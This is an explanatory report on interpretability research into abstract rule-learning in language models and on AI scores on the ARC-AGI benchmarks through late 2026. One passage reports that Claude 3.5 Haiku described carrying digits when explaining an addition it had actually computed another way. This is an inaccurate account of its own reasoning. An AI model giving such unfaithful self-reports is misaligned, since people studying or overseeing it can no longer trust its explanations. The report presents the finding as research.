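*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied Llama3-70B, an openly released model with 70 billion weights. Each prompt contained two complete examples of a rule and the first two items of a third example. The researchers used random tokens, the pieces into which a model splits text, as the items so that familiar associations couldn't help. The model completed the third example correctly 95% of the time.

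Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention head do the work in turn. With syllables in place of their random tokens, an ABA prompt looks like this:

```
ga ti ga
li na li
wo fe ?
```

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, turn tokens into roles. At the second "ga", such a head compares the token with the earlier ones and puts most of its weight on the first "ga". It fetches mainly the position of that token within the example, not its identity. The output therefore marks the third item as "same as the first", which is role A. In an ABB example it would mark the third item as "same as the second", role B.
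2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, continue the pattern over roles. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the third item of each complete example, find role A there, and predict that role A comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, turn the role back into a token. They attend to the item with role A in the unfinished example, "wo", and raise its score as the next token.

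The Abstractor performs the first step by design. The last step resembles looking up a variable's value in a computer program. Together, the three steps bind "wo" to role A for the length of one prompt.

The main evidence comes from activation patching on pairs of prompts such as these:

```
Run 1 (ABA)            Run 2 (ABB)
ga ti ga               ti ga ga
li na li               na li li
wo fe ?  →  wo         fe wo ?  →  wo
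```

Both runs have the same third items and the same right answer. Suppose a researcher copies a head's output at the third items from run 2 into run 1. If the output carries the token, the model's answer should stay the same. If it carries the role, the model should now apply ABB to "wo fe" and answer "fe", which is wrong for both original prompts.

Yang and colleagues measured how far each patch moved the model towards the predicted answer. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit. If "wo" scores 9 and "fe" scores 4 before the patch, and they score 5 and 8 after it, the effect is (8 − 5) − (4 − 9) = 8. Patching roles had an effect at the third items in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. To find the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule the same and swapped "wo" and "fe" in the unfinished example. This swap had an effect at the end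 of the prompt in later layers. Relatively few heads produced each effect, and the three sets of heads hardly overlapped.

When the researchers disabled the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling low-scoring heads in the same layers had a similar effect only after almost all the heads were disabled. Yang and colleagues conclude that the heads are both necessary and sufficient for the task. "Sufficient" is too strong, because patching shows only that changing the heads changes the answer. To show sufficiency, they would have to disable everything else and find that the model can still do the task. The patching and disabling experiments each used only 20 prompts.

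The roles are not perfectly abstract either. The first two kinds of head produced similar outputs mainly when the roles matched, but also, to a lesser extent, when the tokens matched. Yang and colleagues suggest that this token information could explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logic is the same.

The published version of the study covers 13 models from four families. The evidence was robust in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and less clear in GPT-2, the oldest family.

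### Two relatives of the new heads

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, which continue literal repetitions. If "ga ti" occurred earlier and the text now reaches "ga", an induction head predicts "ti". It can't predict "fe" after "wo" if "wo fe" hasn't occurred before. Yang and colleagues scored every head as an ordinary induction head and as a symbolic one, and the two scores were almost unrelated (correlation 0.13).

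Symbolic induction heads are much closer to the heads that produce function vectors, which Eric Todd and colleagues described in 2023. A function vector is a pattern of activity that represents a task the model has picked up from examples, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding the vector to the model's activity on another prompt can make it perform that task. Heads' scores for symbolic induction and for producing function vectors had a correlation of 0.82, so these are largely the same heads. This overlap links the ABA circuit to a mechanism that models also use for tasks involving meaning.

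### Longer chains of reasoning

Continuing ABA is a simple task, so a circuit that explains it might have little to do with how a model follows an argument. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied a harder task in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*. Their models received between 8 and 18 facts and rules that used letters for statements, such as "A is true" and "if A, then D", and had to write out a chain of deductions.

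Most tokens in these chains were easy to predict. The models were uncertain mainly when they had to choose which known statement to use next, whether to add a second one, and which rule to apply. Nguyen and colleagues built pairs of prompts that differed only in what should determine one of these choices, and used patching to find the heads responsible. About 3% of heads handled the parts of a single deduction. Heads that read the facts and rules tended to be in earlier layers than heads that made the choices. Higher layers mainly combined information and followed the overall strategy, such as exploring every rule that applies to A before moving on to D.

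The researchers then disabled these heads and tested the models on other benchmarks. Scores on two established tests of deduction fell sharply, while scores on a test of general knowledge fell only slightly. This is a better control than Yang and colleagues' because it shows the damage was fairly specific. However, the study examined only attention heads, not the small feedforward network that makes up the other half of each layer. The prompts also included worked examples showing how to lay out each step. Even so, Qwen3-8B got only about 65% of the steps right and Llama-3.1-8B about 50%, so the circuit's procedure often fails.

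Keller and Eisenmann (2026) argue in *Understanding Large Language Models* that the training objective defines which outputs are good but leaves open what mechanism produces them. They say it therefore misunderstands optimization to claim that a system trained to predict text can only repeat patterns from that text. The ABA circuit supports them on this point, since random tokens leave little to repeat except the pattern itself.

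### Networks trained on nothing but the rule

These mechanisms may have developed because of the transformer, which compares items with inner products much as a relational bottleneck does, or because of the training data. Studying a finished language model can't show which, so Li and Webb trained small networks from scratch to separate the two. Each prompt had one complete example of ABA or ABB and the first two tokens of another, as in "ga ti ga wo fe". The standard network was a transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and about 90 million weights.

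These networks also developed symbol abstraction heads, three of them in one early layer. To test whether a network represents the rule in the same way whatever the tokens are, Li and Webb used an intervention on the third token. They averaged the activity there over 1,000 ABA prompts to get a vector e_A, and over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same tokens to get e_B. Given a new ABA prompt with activity z at that token, they changed it at every layer to

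z − e_A + e_B

and left the text alone. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gives exactly the answer the other rule requires. A high flip rate means that one direction in the activity stands for the switch between rules across different tokens, and that the network uses it. It is therefore a causal relative of the parallelism score, which only measures whether such directions line up.

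More varied training data led to higher flip rates:

| What varied in training | Least varied | Most varied |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different examples | near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 upwards |
| Size of the vocabulary, with two rules | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | close to 100% from 500 upwards |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 rules | 95% with 10 rules |
| Share of tokens that only ever had one role | near 0% when all did | 98% when none did |

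The last row is the most informative. Networks trained on 200 examples also failed on new prompts, so they had only memorized the old ones. But when every token had a fixed role in training, the networks still scored near the ceiling on new prompts of the same kind. They could do so by learning which tokens act as A and which as B. With a small vocabulary, these networks failed when Li and Webb reversed the roles at test time. With a larger vocabulary, networks generalized well regardless of how many tokens had fixed roles in training. Two networks can therefore give the same answers on familiar prompts for different reasons, and only the intervention or the reversed test can distinguish them.

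The comparison between two rules and ten is less controlled because the length of the patterns changed along with their number. The two rules, ABA and ABB, were patterns of three tokens, while the ten were patterns of five, such as ABCBA.

Li and Webb took most of these measurements when a network first reached 95% accuracy. With more training, the flip rate in networks with small vocabularies rose sharply as well. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, the standard transformer had a flip rate of 0% when it first solved the task, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. A much smaller transformer, with two layers and half a million weights, took longer to learn the task but already had a flip rate of 96% when its accuracy converged. Li and Webb think it lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large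 language models* (2025) also reports that two layers are enough to learn an abstract template.

### A rotation that picks the answer

Li and Webb's networks inferred the rule much as Llama does, but they had no symbolic induction heads or retrieval heads to apply it. Instead, the activity at the last position kept the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate subspaces, one for each role, and later layers rotated these subspaces if the rule was ABA.

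A simplified version with two slots shows why this works. Let a be the code for "wo", which has role A, and b the code for "fe", which has role B. The activity starts as (a, b), and the output layer always reads the second slot. Under ABB, the activity stays the same, so the output layer reads b and the network outputs "fe". Under ABA, the network rotates the activity by a quarter turn to (−b, a), so the output layer reads a and the network outputs "wo". The rule only determines whether the turn happens, so it doesn't need to specify a token.

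To check this account, Li and Webb used prompts that always ended in the same two tokens, in either order. They trained a decoder on ABA prompts to tell whether "wo" was the answer, which under that rule is the same as telling whether "wo" had role A. They then tested it on ABB prompts, where the answer has role B instead. The decoder tracked the role every time in the first five layers and the answer every time from the eighth layer on, switching between the two in the layers between. The activity also moved along an arc from layer to layer, as expected from a rotation. This evidence comes from decoding and observation. Li and Webb's intervention changed the rule, not the rotation itself, so their account of the second stage is less secure than their account of the first.

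They suggest, but haven't tested, that networks may need more rules, and more uncertainty about which one applies, to develop the other two kinds of head. Two transformers can both continue "wo fe" correctly using different procedures.

### What is left of the case for special architectures

Li and Webb then removed features of the transformer that seem useful for handling symbols. One version had separate feedforward weights for every position, so it could not reuse at one position what it had learned at another. A second used the same vector to compare tokens and to carry their content. A third replaced the inner product with a small learned network. With a vocabulary of 10,000, the first two reached a flip rate of 100%, as the ordinary transformer did, and the third averaged about 90%.

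They also tried a plain multilayer perceptron, which takes the whole prompt as one long list of numbers and has no attention. Its flip rate was 100% in all five runs, and it failed under the same conditions as the transformer, when most tokens had a fixed role and the vocabulary was small. It took about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. Nobody has yet worked out how it solves the task.

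The results were similar on a second task, where a network reads a sequence such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to answer "tall". In 2023 Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that language models solve such problems with binding IDs. The model adds one vector to the codes for both "Alice" and "friendly", and another to the codes for both "Bob" and "tall", so that matching vectors show what belongs together. When Li and Webb swapped the two vectors, the transformer and the perceptron both switched to the other person's attribute every time. The rate of switching fell to 44% when each token had served only as a name or only as an attribute in training, and to 23% when the vocabulary had five tokens.

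These results count against the claim that a network needs a relational bottleneck, or even attention, to learn an abstract rule that it can apply to many tokens. But a special architecture can still reduce the training data needed and help with new items, which matters most where varied examples are scarce. The Emergent Symbol Binding Network learned ABA and ABB from five images and applied the rules to 95 others. Li and Webb's networks had a flip rate of 100% only with 100,000 examples or more, and their test tokens came from the training vocabulary. A token that never occurs in training would still pose the problem of the fourth bit.

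### Brain-style geometry

Zeng and Wang applied CCGP, the test of whether a decoder transfers to unseen conditions, to language models. They used a text version of the task in which hospital patients had to work out a hidden context, replacing the images with made-up words such as "baf". Their preprint covers 30 sessions for each of 11 open models, which range from half a billion to 72 billion weights.

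Only 16.2% of these sessions showed inference, which was judged, as with the patients, by the answers right after the first error following a switch. Larger models showed inference more often. CCGP for the context, measured across different words, was 0.85 in sessions with inference and 0.75 in the others (chance is 0.5). The difference was largest in the higher layers. CCGP for the words was about 0.99 in both groups, so the groups differed in how the models represented the context.

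The comparison has a serious weakness, because some of the difference between sessions with and without inference could be a difference between large and small models. Larger models inferred the context more often and also tended to have more abstract geometry. Zeng and Wang pooled sessions from all the models, and their significance test shuffled the labels across sessions without keeping each model's sessions together. The comparison with people, who showed inference more often, is also uneven, because Zeng and Wang excluded 17 of 58 participants for scoring below 80% overall but kept any model session that was reliably above chance just before the switches.

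Two training experiments avoid the first problem because they compare the same models before and after training. In one, the researchers trained the models to predict sequences from the task, using words that didn't appear in the test. The share of sessions showing inference rose to 76.1%, and CCGP for the context also increased. The other experiment only trained the models to make the direction from one context to the other parallel across conditions, and likewise for responses and rewards, without any practice at predicting answers. The share of sessions showing inference rose to 43.2%. This training had a large effect when applied to the middle or higher layers, but little effect when applied only to the lower layers.

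That second experiment is the closest anyone has come to changing abstract geometry directly and seeing reasoning improve. But to decide which directions should be parallel, the researchers had to sort the training data by the true hidden context and the correct response. The models may have improved because this sorting taught them what the contexts were, not because parallel directions help by themselves. Repeating the training with scrambled context labels would help distinguish these explanations.

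Nobody seems to have checked the manuscript closely, either. Its reference list includes "The Emergence of Logical Consistency in Reasoning Models", a paper that may not exist, with the authors given as "Brown, A., Smith, J. & al, et." Another entry cites a GPT-5 "technical report" whose title doesn't match the system card that OpenAI published. Some mentions of supplementary figures are missing the figure number. The doubtful entries support only background remarks, so they don't directly undermine the measurements, but the results are best treated as preliminary until another group replicates them.

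### Concepts shared across languages

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked for abstractions that a model had formed from ordinary text, unlike roles and hidden contexts, which an experimenter set up. They trained a second network to represent the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as a combination of features, each of which tends to respond to one recognizable thing. They then traced how the features influenced one another on particular prompts.

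Researchers asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, along with other features that tracked which language to answer in. The researchers could also change the operation and its input separately. Replacing the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" changed the operation in every language, and replacing "small" with "hot" changed the input. The model had therefore represented what it needed to find the opposite without including the language.

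Anthropic reported that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The sharing is incomplete, however, and English seems to have a privileged position in the model.

The method also captures only part of what the model does. Lindsey and colleagues said that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples were among its successes. The second network reproduces the original's activity imperfectly, so an explanation can leave out whatever that network fails to capture. The interventions partly protect against this, because they change the original model and show whether it responds as the explanation predicts.

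### The J-space

If a concept is abstract, many different processes should be able to use it. Gurnee and colleagues argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that Claude has a set of representations that work this way. They found these representations by looking for concepts that the model could put into words, whether or not it ever does.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures what a small change in the activity at one layer does to the model's later output. Let h_ℓ,t be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and let h_final,t′ be the stream in the last layer at the same or a later position t′. The lens averages the effect of one on the other over positions and over 1,000 texts:

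J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Multiplying the current activity by J_ℓ, and then by the matrix that turns the last layer into word scores, gives a list of the words that this activity tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over texts matters because an activity pattern might lead to a word in one text by accident. The J-space consists of the patterns made by adding a small number of these word directions.

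The lists often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lists included "halfway" and "done". On other prompts, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or identified what a protein does from its sequence. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and they become predictions of the next word in the last few. Yang and colleagues' circuit goes through similar phases, from tokens to something more abstract and back to tokens.

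When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. They also trained a model to answer in terms of principles such as honesty if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour. Removing the new concepts from the J-space largely undid the improvement, so abstract concepts that the model could have reported were affecting what it did.

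Although the researchers describe extensions to longer phrases, the lens finds only concepts with one-token names, which is an important limitation for studying abstraction. "Same as the first syllable" has no such name, so the lens could easily miss the roles in an ABA pattern. Finding out whether those roles lie inside the J-space would show whether the model can use them for anything besides continuing the pattern.

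The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop that theory, and Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes their response. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that the study was still changing while they discussed it with Anthropic, partly because of their questions. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. They also note that the brain's workspace is thought to rely on signals that loop back, while the broadcasting they found happens in a single forward pass. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a small reproduction on an open model. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude because its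 weights are private.

### The same picture from two different networks

In 2025 Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed that a network can perform well even if it is badly organized inside. They compared small networks that each draw one picture by taking the coordinates of a pixel and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The others learned to draw the same pictures through conventional training.

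The two kinds of network produced practically the same picture of a skull, but their insides were very different. In the bred network, changing a single weight could open and close the skull's mouth without changing the rest of the face. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organization a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles separately what should be one thing, such as the symmetry of the face, and entangled because things that should be independent affect each other. The researchers suspect that large language models have the same fault, and that it limits how well they generalize and learn new things.

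Li and Webb's networks show that something like this can happen with abstract rules. When every token had a fixed role, the networks answered correctly but had no general representation of the rule that the intervention could switch. Varied training data removed the problem, however, and a network trained on a single picture has about the least varied data possible. The skull may therefore be weak evidence about a model trained on a large share of the internet. The bred networks also had an advantage, because the pictures came from the same process that shaped the networks, and visitors could favour networks whose small changes produced sensible variations. The features that Claude shares across languages are further evidence against fracture, especially if larger models share more of them.

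The hypothesis could still hold for subjects on which a model has seen little text, where Li and Webb's results suggest the model is most likely to rely on shortcuts. Researchers could test this by measuring flip rates for the same rule in common and rare subjects within one model. If the hypothesis is right, a vector that switches the rule in everyday sentences should often fail to switch it in a rare subject, such as an obscure programming language, even when the model answers correctly in both.

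## How AI systems perform on tests of abstraction

Li and Webb could tell an abstract rule from a shortcut because they could change the activity inside their networks. Outsiders can't do that to most commercial AI systems, whose weights are private, so they have to judge these systems by their answers. This works only if a shortcut and the intended rule lead to different answers, and researchers have argued for years about which tests meet that condition.

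### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, several kinds of analogy problem, including letter-string problems like those that Copycat solves. Some of the harder letter-string problems required reversing a string or carrying a pattern over from letters to numbers. GPT-3 did as well as or better than university students on most of the problems.

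Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the model relied on the huge amount of text that uses the ordinary alphabet. In 2024 they gave people and three GPT models similar problems with a reordered alphabet, and showed the new order with each problem. Suppose e and n swap places, so that part of the alphabet runs "l m e o". If "abc" changes to "abd", then "klm" should change to "kle", but a solver that falls back on the ordinary alphabet will answer "kln". People did well with either kind of alphabet, while the models' accuracy dropped sharply when the order changed.

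Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered problems also tested counting. To find what follows m in an unfamiliar order, a solver has to locate m in the list and move along it, and language models at the time were bad at keeping track of positions. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to number the letters, it did about as well as people.

GPT-4's success with code is good evidence that it had found the relation, because code can look up a letter's neighbour, but GPT-4 still had to work out from the example that the neighbour mattered. However, the people in Lewis and Mitchell's study had no code, and they too knew only the ordinary alphabet by heart. GPT-4 seems to have been able to infer the rule but not to apply it reliably to unfamiliar material without a tool.

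Lewis and Mitchell later altered other problems from the 2023 study. In a grid of digits with one missing, for example, they moved the gap from its usual place in the bottom right corner, and the models again lost much more accuracy than people did. All these models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful because a solver that doesn't understand the rule may fail after a change that wouldn't affect someone who does.

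### Right answers from the wrong rule

In 2023 Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Mitchell published ConceptARC, a set of 160 fairly simple puzzles in the style of ARC, with ten for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". A solver that has grasped a concept should solve most of its ten puzzles, whereas solving a single one could be luck.

Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues used ConceptARC in 2025 to test OpenAI's o3 and other recent models. They collected each model's stated rule and output grid, and compared both with people's. Some rules were wrong, some expressed the intended concept, and others fitted the examples for a reason the designers hadn't intended. For example, a task might require the solver to keep the upper of two shapes. If a model receives the grid as text, with a digit for each colour, the upper shape might happen to have the higher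 digit in every example. "Keep the shape with the higher digit" would then produce the right grids, although a person looking at coloured shapes would be unlikely to think of it.

When given the grids as text, the best models produced the right output about as often as people did, but the models' rules captured the intended concept far less often. When given the grids as images, the models were much less accurate, but many of the rules they stated were the intended ones, which they then failed to apply. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore overestimate their grasp of the concepts in text and underestimate it in images.

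A stated rule is not necessarily the one that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, it works out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum separately, but when it explains its answer, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one. People also give wrong accounts of how they reached an answer. Beger and colleagues' comparison is still informative because people and models had to state rules for the same puzzles, and the difference between them was large.

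In a 2026 article on evaluating AI systems, Mitchell recommends more broadly that researchers borrow methods from psychologists who study infants and animals, since those psychologists can't rely on their subjects' explanations either. She advises researchers to look for ways a subject could succeed without the ability being tested, run controls that would reveal them, vary the materials, and study errors as closely as right answers. Sheng Hu's team ran such a control when it gave networks only the answer choices from RAVEN. Mitchell also wants researchers to repeat one another's experiments, which is how doubts arose about whether infants learn the ABB rule.

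### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 give the solver a few finished examples of each rule, but ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, gives none. It consists of 135 turn-based games on a coloured grid, and the player receives no instructions or goal. The player has to learn what each control does by trying it, and work out what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the abilities involved as exploration, modelling how the game works, setting a goal, and planning how to reach it. In one game, tu93, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols.

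The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. If h is the number of actions a person needed for a level and a is the number the AI system used, then

score = (h / a)², with a maximum of 1

If the person needed 10 actions and the system took 100, the score is (10 / 100)² = 0.01, or 1%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%. Only actions that change the state of the game count, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score. Later levels carry more weight because they require a deeper understanding of the game.

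To save money, the foundation also planned to stop systems at five times the human count. If it applies that limit to actions, the run in the example would end after 50 actions and score zero. The lowest possible score for a completed level would also then be 4%.

In a forum thread that Qiksolve reproduces, Chollet says the formula is meant to discount brute force. He compares it to SPL, a robot navigation measure that lowers a robot's score for taking a longer route than necessary. A critic in the same thread objects that a test the average person can fail is a poor test of general intelligence.

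The critic has a point, because the formula compares AI systems with a better-than-average player. People can solve all the games, but The Decoder reports that the baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A player would get that score by using about 1.44 times as many actions as the baseline to finish every level. But Alberto writes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%. If OpenAI's estimate is right, an AI system could score 50% and still be as efficient as the average tester.

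### From below 1% to 100%

General-purpose models now solve nearly all of the older puzzles. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported the first high score on ARC-AGI-1. High scores on ARC-AGI-2 took longer, but the scores listed in IntuitionLabs' *GPT-5.2 · ARC-AGI-2* tripled between two OpenAI models released in late 2025. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed five models at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

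Every model tested on ARC-AGI-3 at launch scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, investigated why. The foundation's staff wrote a winning strategy for each public game, then had coding agents compare it step by step with the two models' reasoning in 160 recorded runs and look for failures that recurred across games. This method relies on AI systems to judge other AI systems' reasoning, although the written strategies give them something definite to check against.

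The analysis traced the low scores to systematic errors in the models' reasoning. OpenAI's engineers saw similar trouble in GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent a long time on each action and made little progress, but they blamed much of it on the official harness, the software that feeds the model observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. GPT-5.5 had also used that harness, so some of the errors found in May may have had the same cause.

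Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly over the summer. In June, ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a record of 1.5%. Alberto wrote in July that GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% was terribly low for a person but astonishingly high for an AI system. Later that month, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Claude Opus 5 had almost quadrupled that score and solved five games that no model had solved before.

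The foundation now reports scores with two harnesses. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. In the table, "official" means the harness the foundation used before it distinguished between the two. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 don't need a harness like this because each puzzle is a single question.

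| Date | Model | Test set | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3 (preview) | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | none | 75.7% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | ARC-AGI-2 | none | 17.6% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | ARC-AGI-2 | none | 54.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | ARC-AGI-1 | none | 98.5% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | ARC-AGI-2 | none | 95.8% |
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | official | 0.37% |
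| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | official | 0.43% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | official | 1.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | official | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, public | official | 13.3% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-3, public | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | official | 30.2% |
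| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private | provider adapter | 99.9% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | ARC-AGI-3 | standard | 49.8% |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | ARC-AGI-3 | provider adapter | 97.5% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | ARC-AGI-3 | standard | 81.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | standard | 70.3% |
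| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | provider adapter | 100% |

The latest figures come from Faisal's account of the results the foundation published on 4 December. The foundation's table confirms GPT-6.2's score of 100%. It also lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2 and 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon, but doesn't specify a harness. The Argon figure matches the one Faisal gives for the provider adapter, so the table probably shows each leading model's best result. The two standard-harness scores for November, 81.2% and 70.3%, come only from Faisal's account.

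The same table shows how differently models perform on the games and the earlier puzzles. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%, and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. These models can infer a rule from good examples, but they apparently can't yet play efficiently when they have to produce the examples themselves. Part of the difference could come from the squared score, which reduces slow success to nearly zero, and part from the harness.

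### Whether memory belongs to the reasoner

GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% without carried-over memory and 100% with it. Counting that memory as part of the reasoner, rather than as outside help, therefore raises its score by about 30 points.

According to OpenAI's account of the official harness in July, a model without that memory lost its private reasoning after each action. It could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but not the plans and inferences behind them. If it worked out that a switch opened a door but didn't put this in a note, it had to work it out again on the next move. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part of it.

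OpenAI changed two settings, one to retain the reasoning and the other to replace the deletions with summaries. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to a sixth of its previous length. The foundation had already made a smaller change around the time of the Opus 4.8 test, when it rewrote the standard prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward.

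Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort also show how much the memory matters. With the provider adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level, even with reasoning off. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the highest level and 17.5% at the lowest, but 35.2% with reasoning off. ARC Prize doesn't explain why a little reasoning was worse than none. Perhaps a model without private reasoning reasons more in its visible notes, which the harness keeps.

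The foundation argues that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, which still let the model keep a memory by writing notes. Choosing what to write involves abstraction, since good notes leave out most of the last screen and keep what will matter later. Outsiders can also read the notes, while the adapter preserves reasoning that even the foundation can't see. Models from different companies are easier to compare because they all play through the same interface.

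OpenAI replies that it trains its models to retain their reasoning, and that they do so in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. The human testers also kept their memories between moves. A person who forgot their thoughts after each move and had only a list of past moves and a few notes would presumably play badly too, but few people would conclude that this person couldn't infer rules.

Some harnesses, unlike this one, contain their builders' knowledge of a game. Before the launch, the foundation and Duke University tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness hand-built for one game. The model scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so most of the knowledge had evidently come from the builders. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general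 settings that any customer can use. He concedes that companies with different settings are not competing on equal terms, but considers this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost.

By this standard, retained reasoning counts as the model's own work, because it contains only what the model has worked out and the adapter contains no information about the games. The adapter score therefore seems the fairer measure of whether a system can infer a rule and a goal. The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with much the same settings, so most of the gap between that score and Astra's 99.9% on the semi-private games must come from the model, unless the semi-private games are much easier, though they were harder for GPT-5.6 Sol.

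The standard score also matters because it measures how well a model can record what it has learned in a form that survives the loss of its working memory. Models differ a great deal in this ability. Without the adapter, Gemini 4 Argon loses almost 48 points and GPT-6.2 Astra about 30. Fable 5.2 loses about 17, if its 97.72% was achieved with the adapter. It is behind GPT-6.2 Astra with the adapter but ahead of it on the standard harness, so the choice of harness changes the ranking as well as the scores.

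Other kinds of memory may work as well as the providers' own. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the contest's prize for best paper with a method that gives a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and lets it search that record with code. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an almost perfect score for a general-purpose harness that developers use in their products. Strands Agents is reporting on its own software, so the foundation's warning about self-reported harness results applies.

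### What Astra writes down

Astra's notes from the standard harness are the best available evidence of how it represents a game. In a game called s5i5, the controls lengthen, shorten and rotate coloured mechanisms. Astra invented a shorthand for its plans, so "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" means lengthen the mechanism in colour 8 to 3, then shorten the one in colour 10 to 2. Astra also noted where each control was on the screen. The shorthand drops the picture and keeps only lengths, positions and controls, so it is an abstraction for choosing moves. Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July, when it translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections.

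This evidence is stronger than the rules that models produced for ConceptARC. Those rules explained an answer, while Astra wrote its notes to guide its play, and the standard harness gave it little other information. The evidence is still selective, because the foundation picked the examples to illustrate a success. A more systematic test would change one entry in the notes, such as the length of a mechanism, and check whether Astra's next moves change to match. This would be a form of activation patching that requires no access to the weights.

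The number of actions is also evidence against brute force. With the provider adapter, Astra at its highest setting used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed the level, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median player is a lower standard than the second-best of ten, but is still hard to beat by a large margin by trying things at random. The foundation found that the leading models either fail to understand how a game works or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they won.

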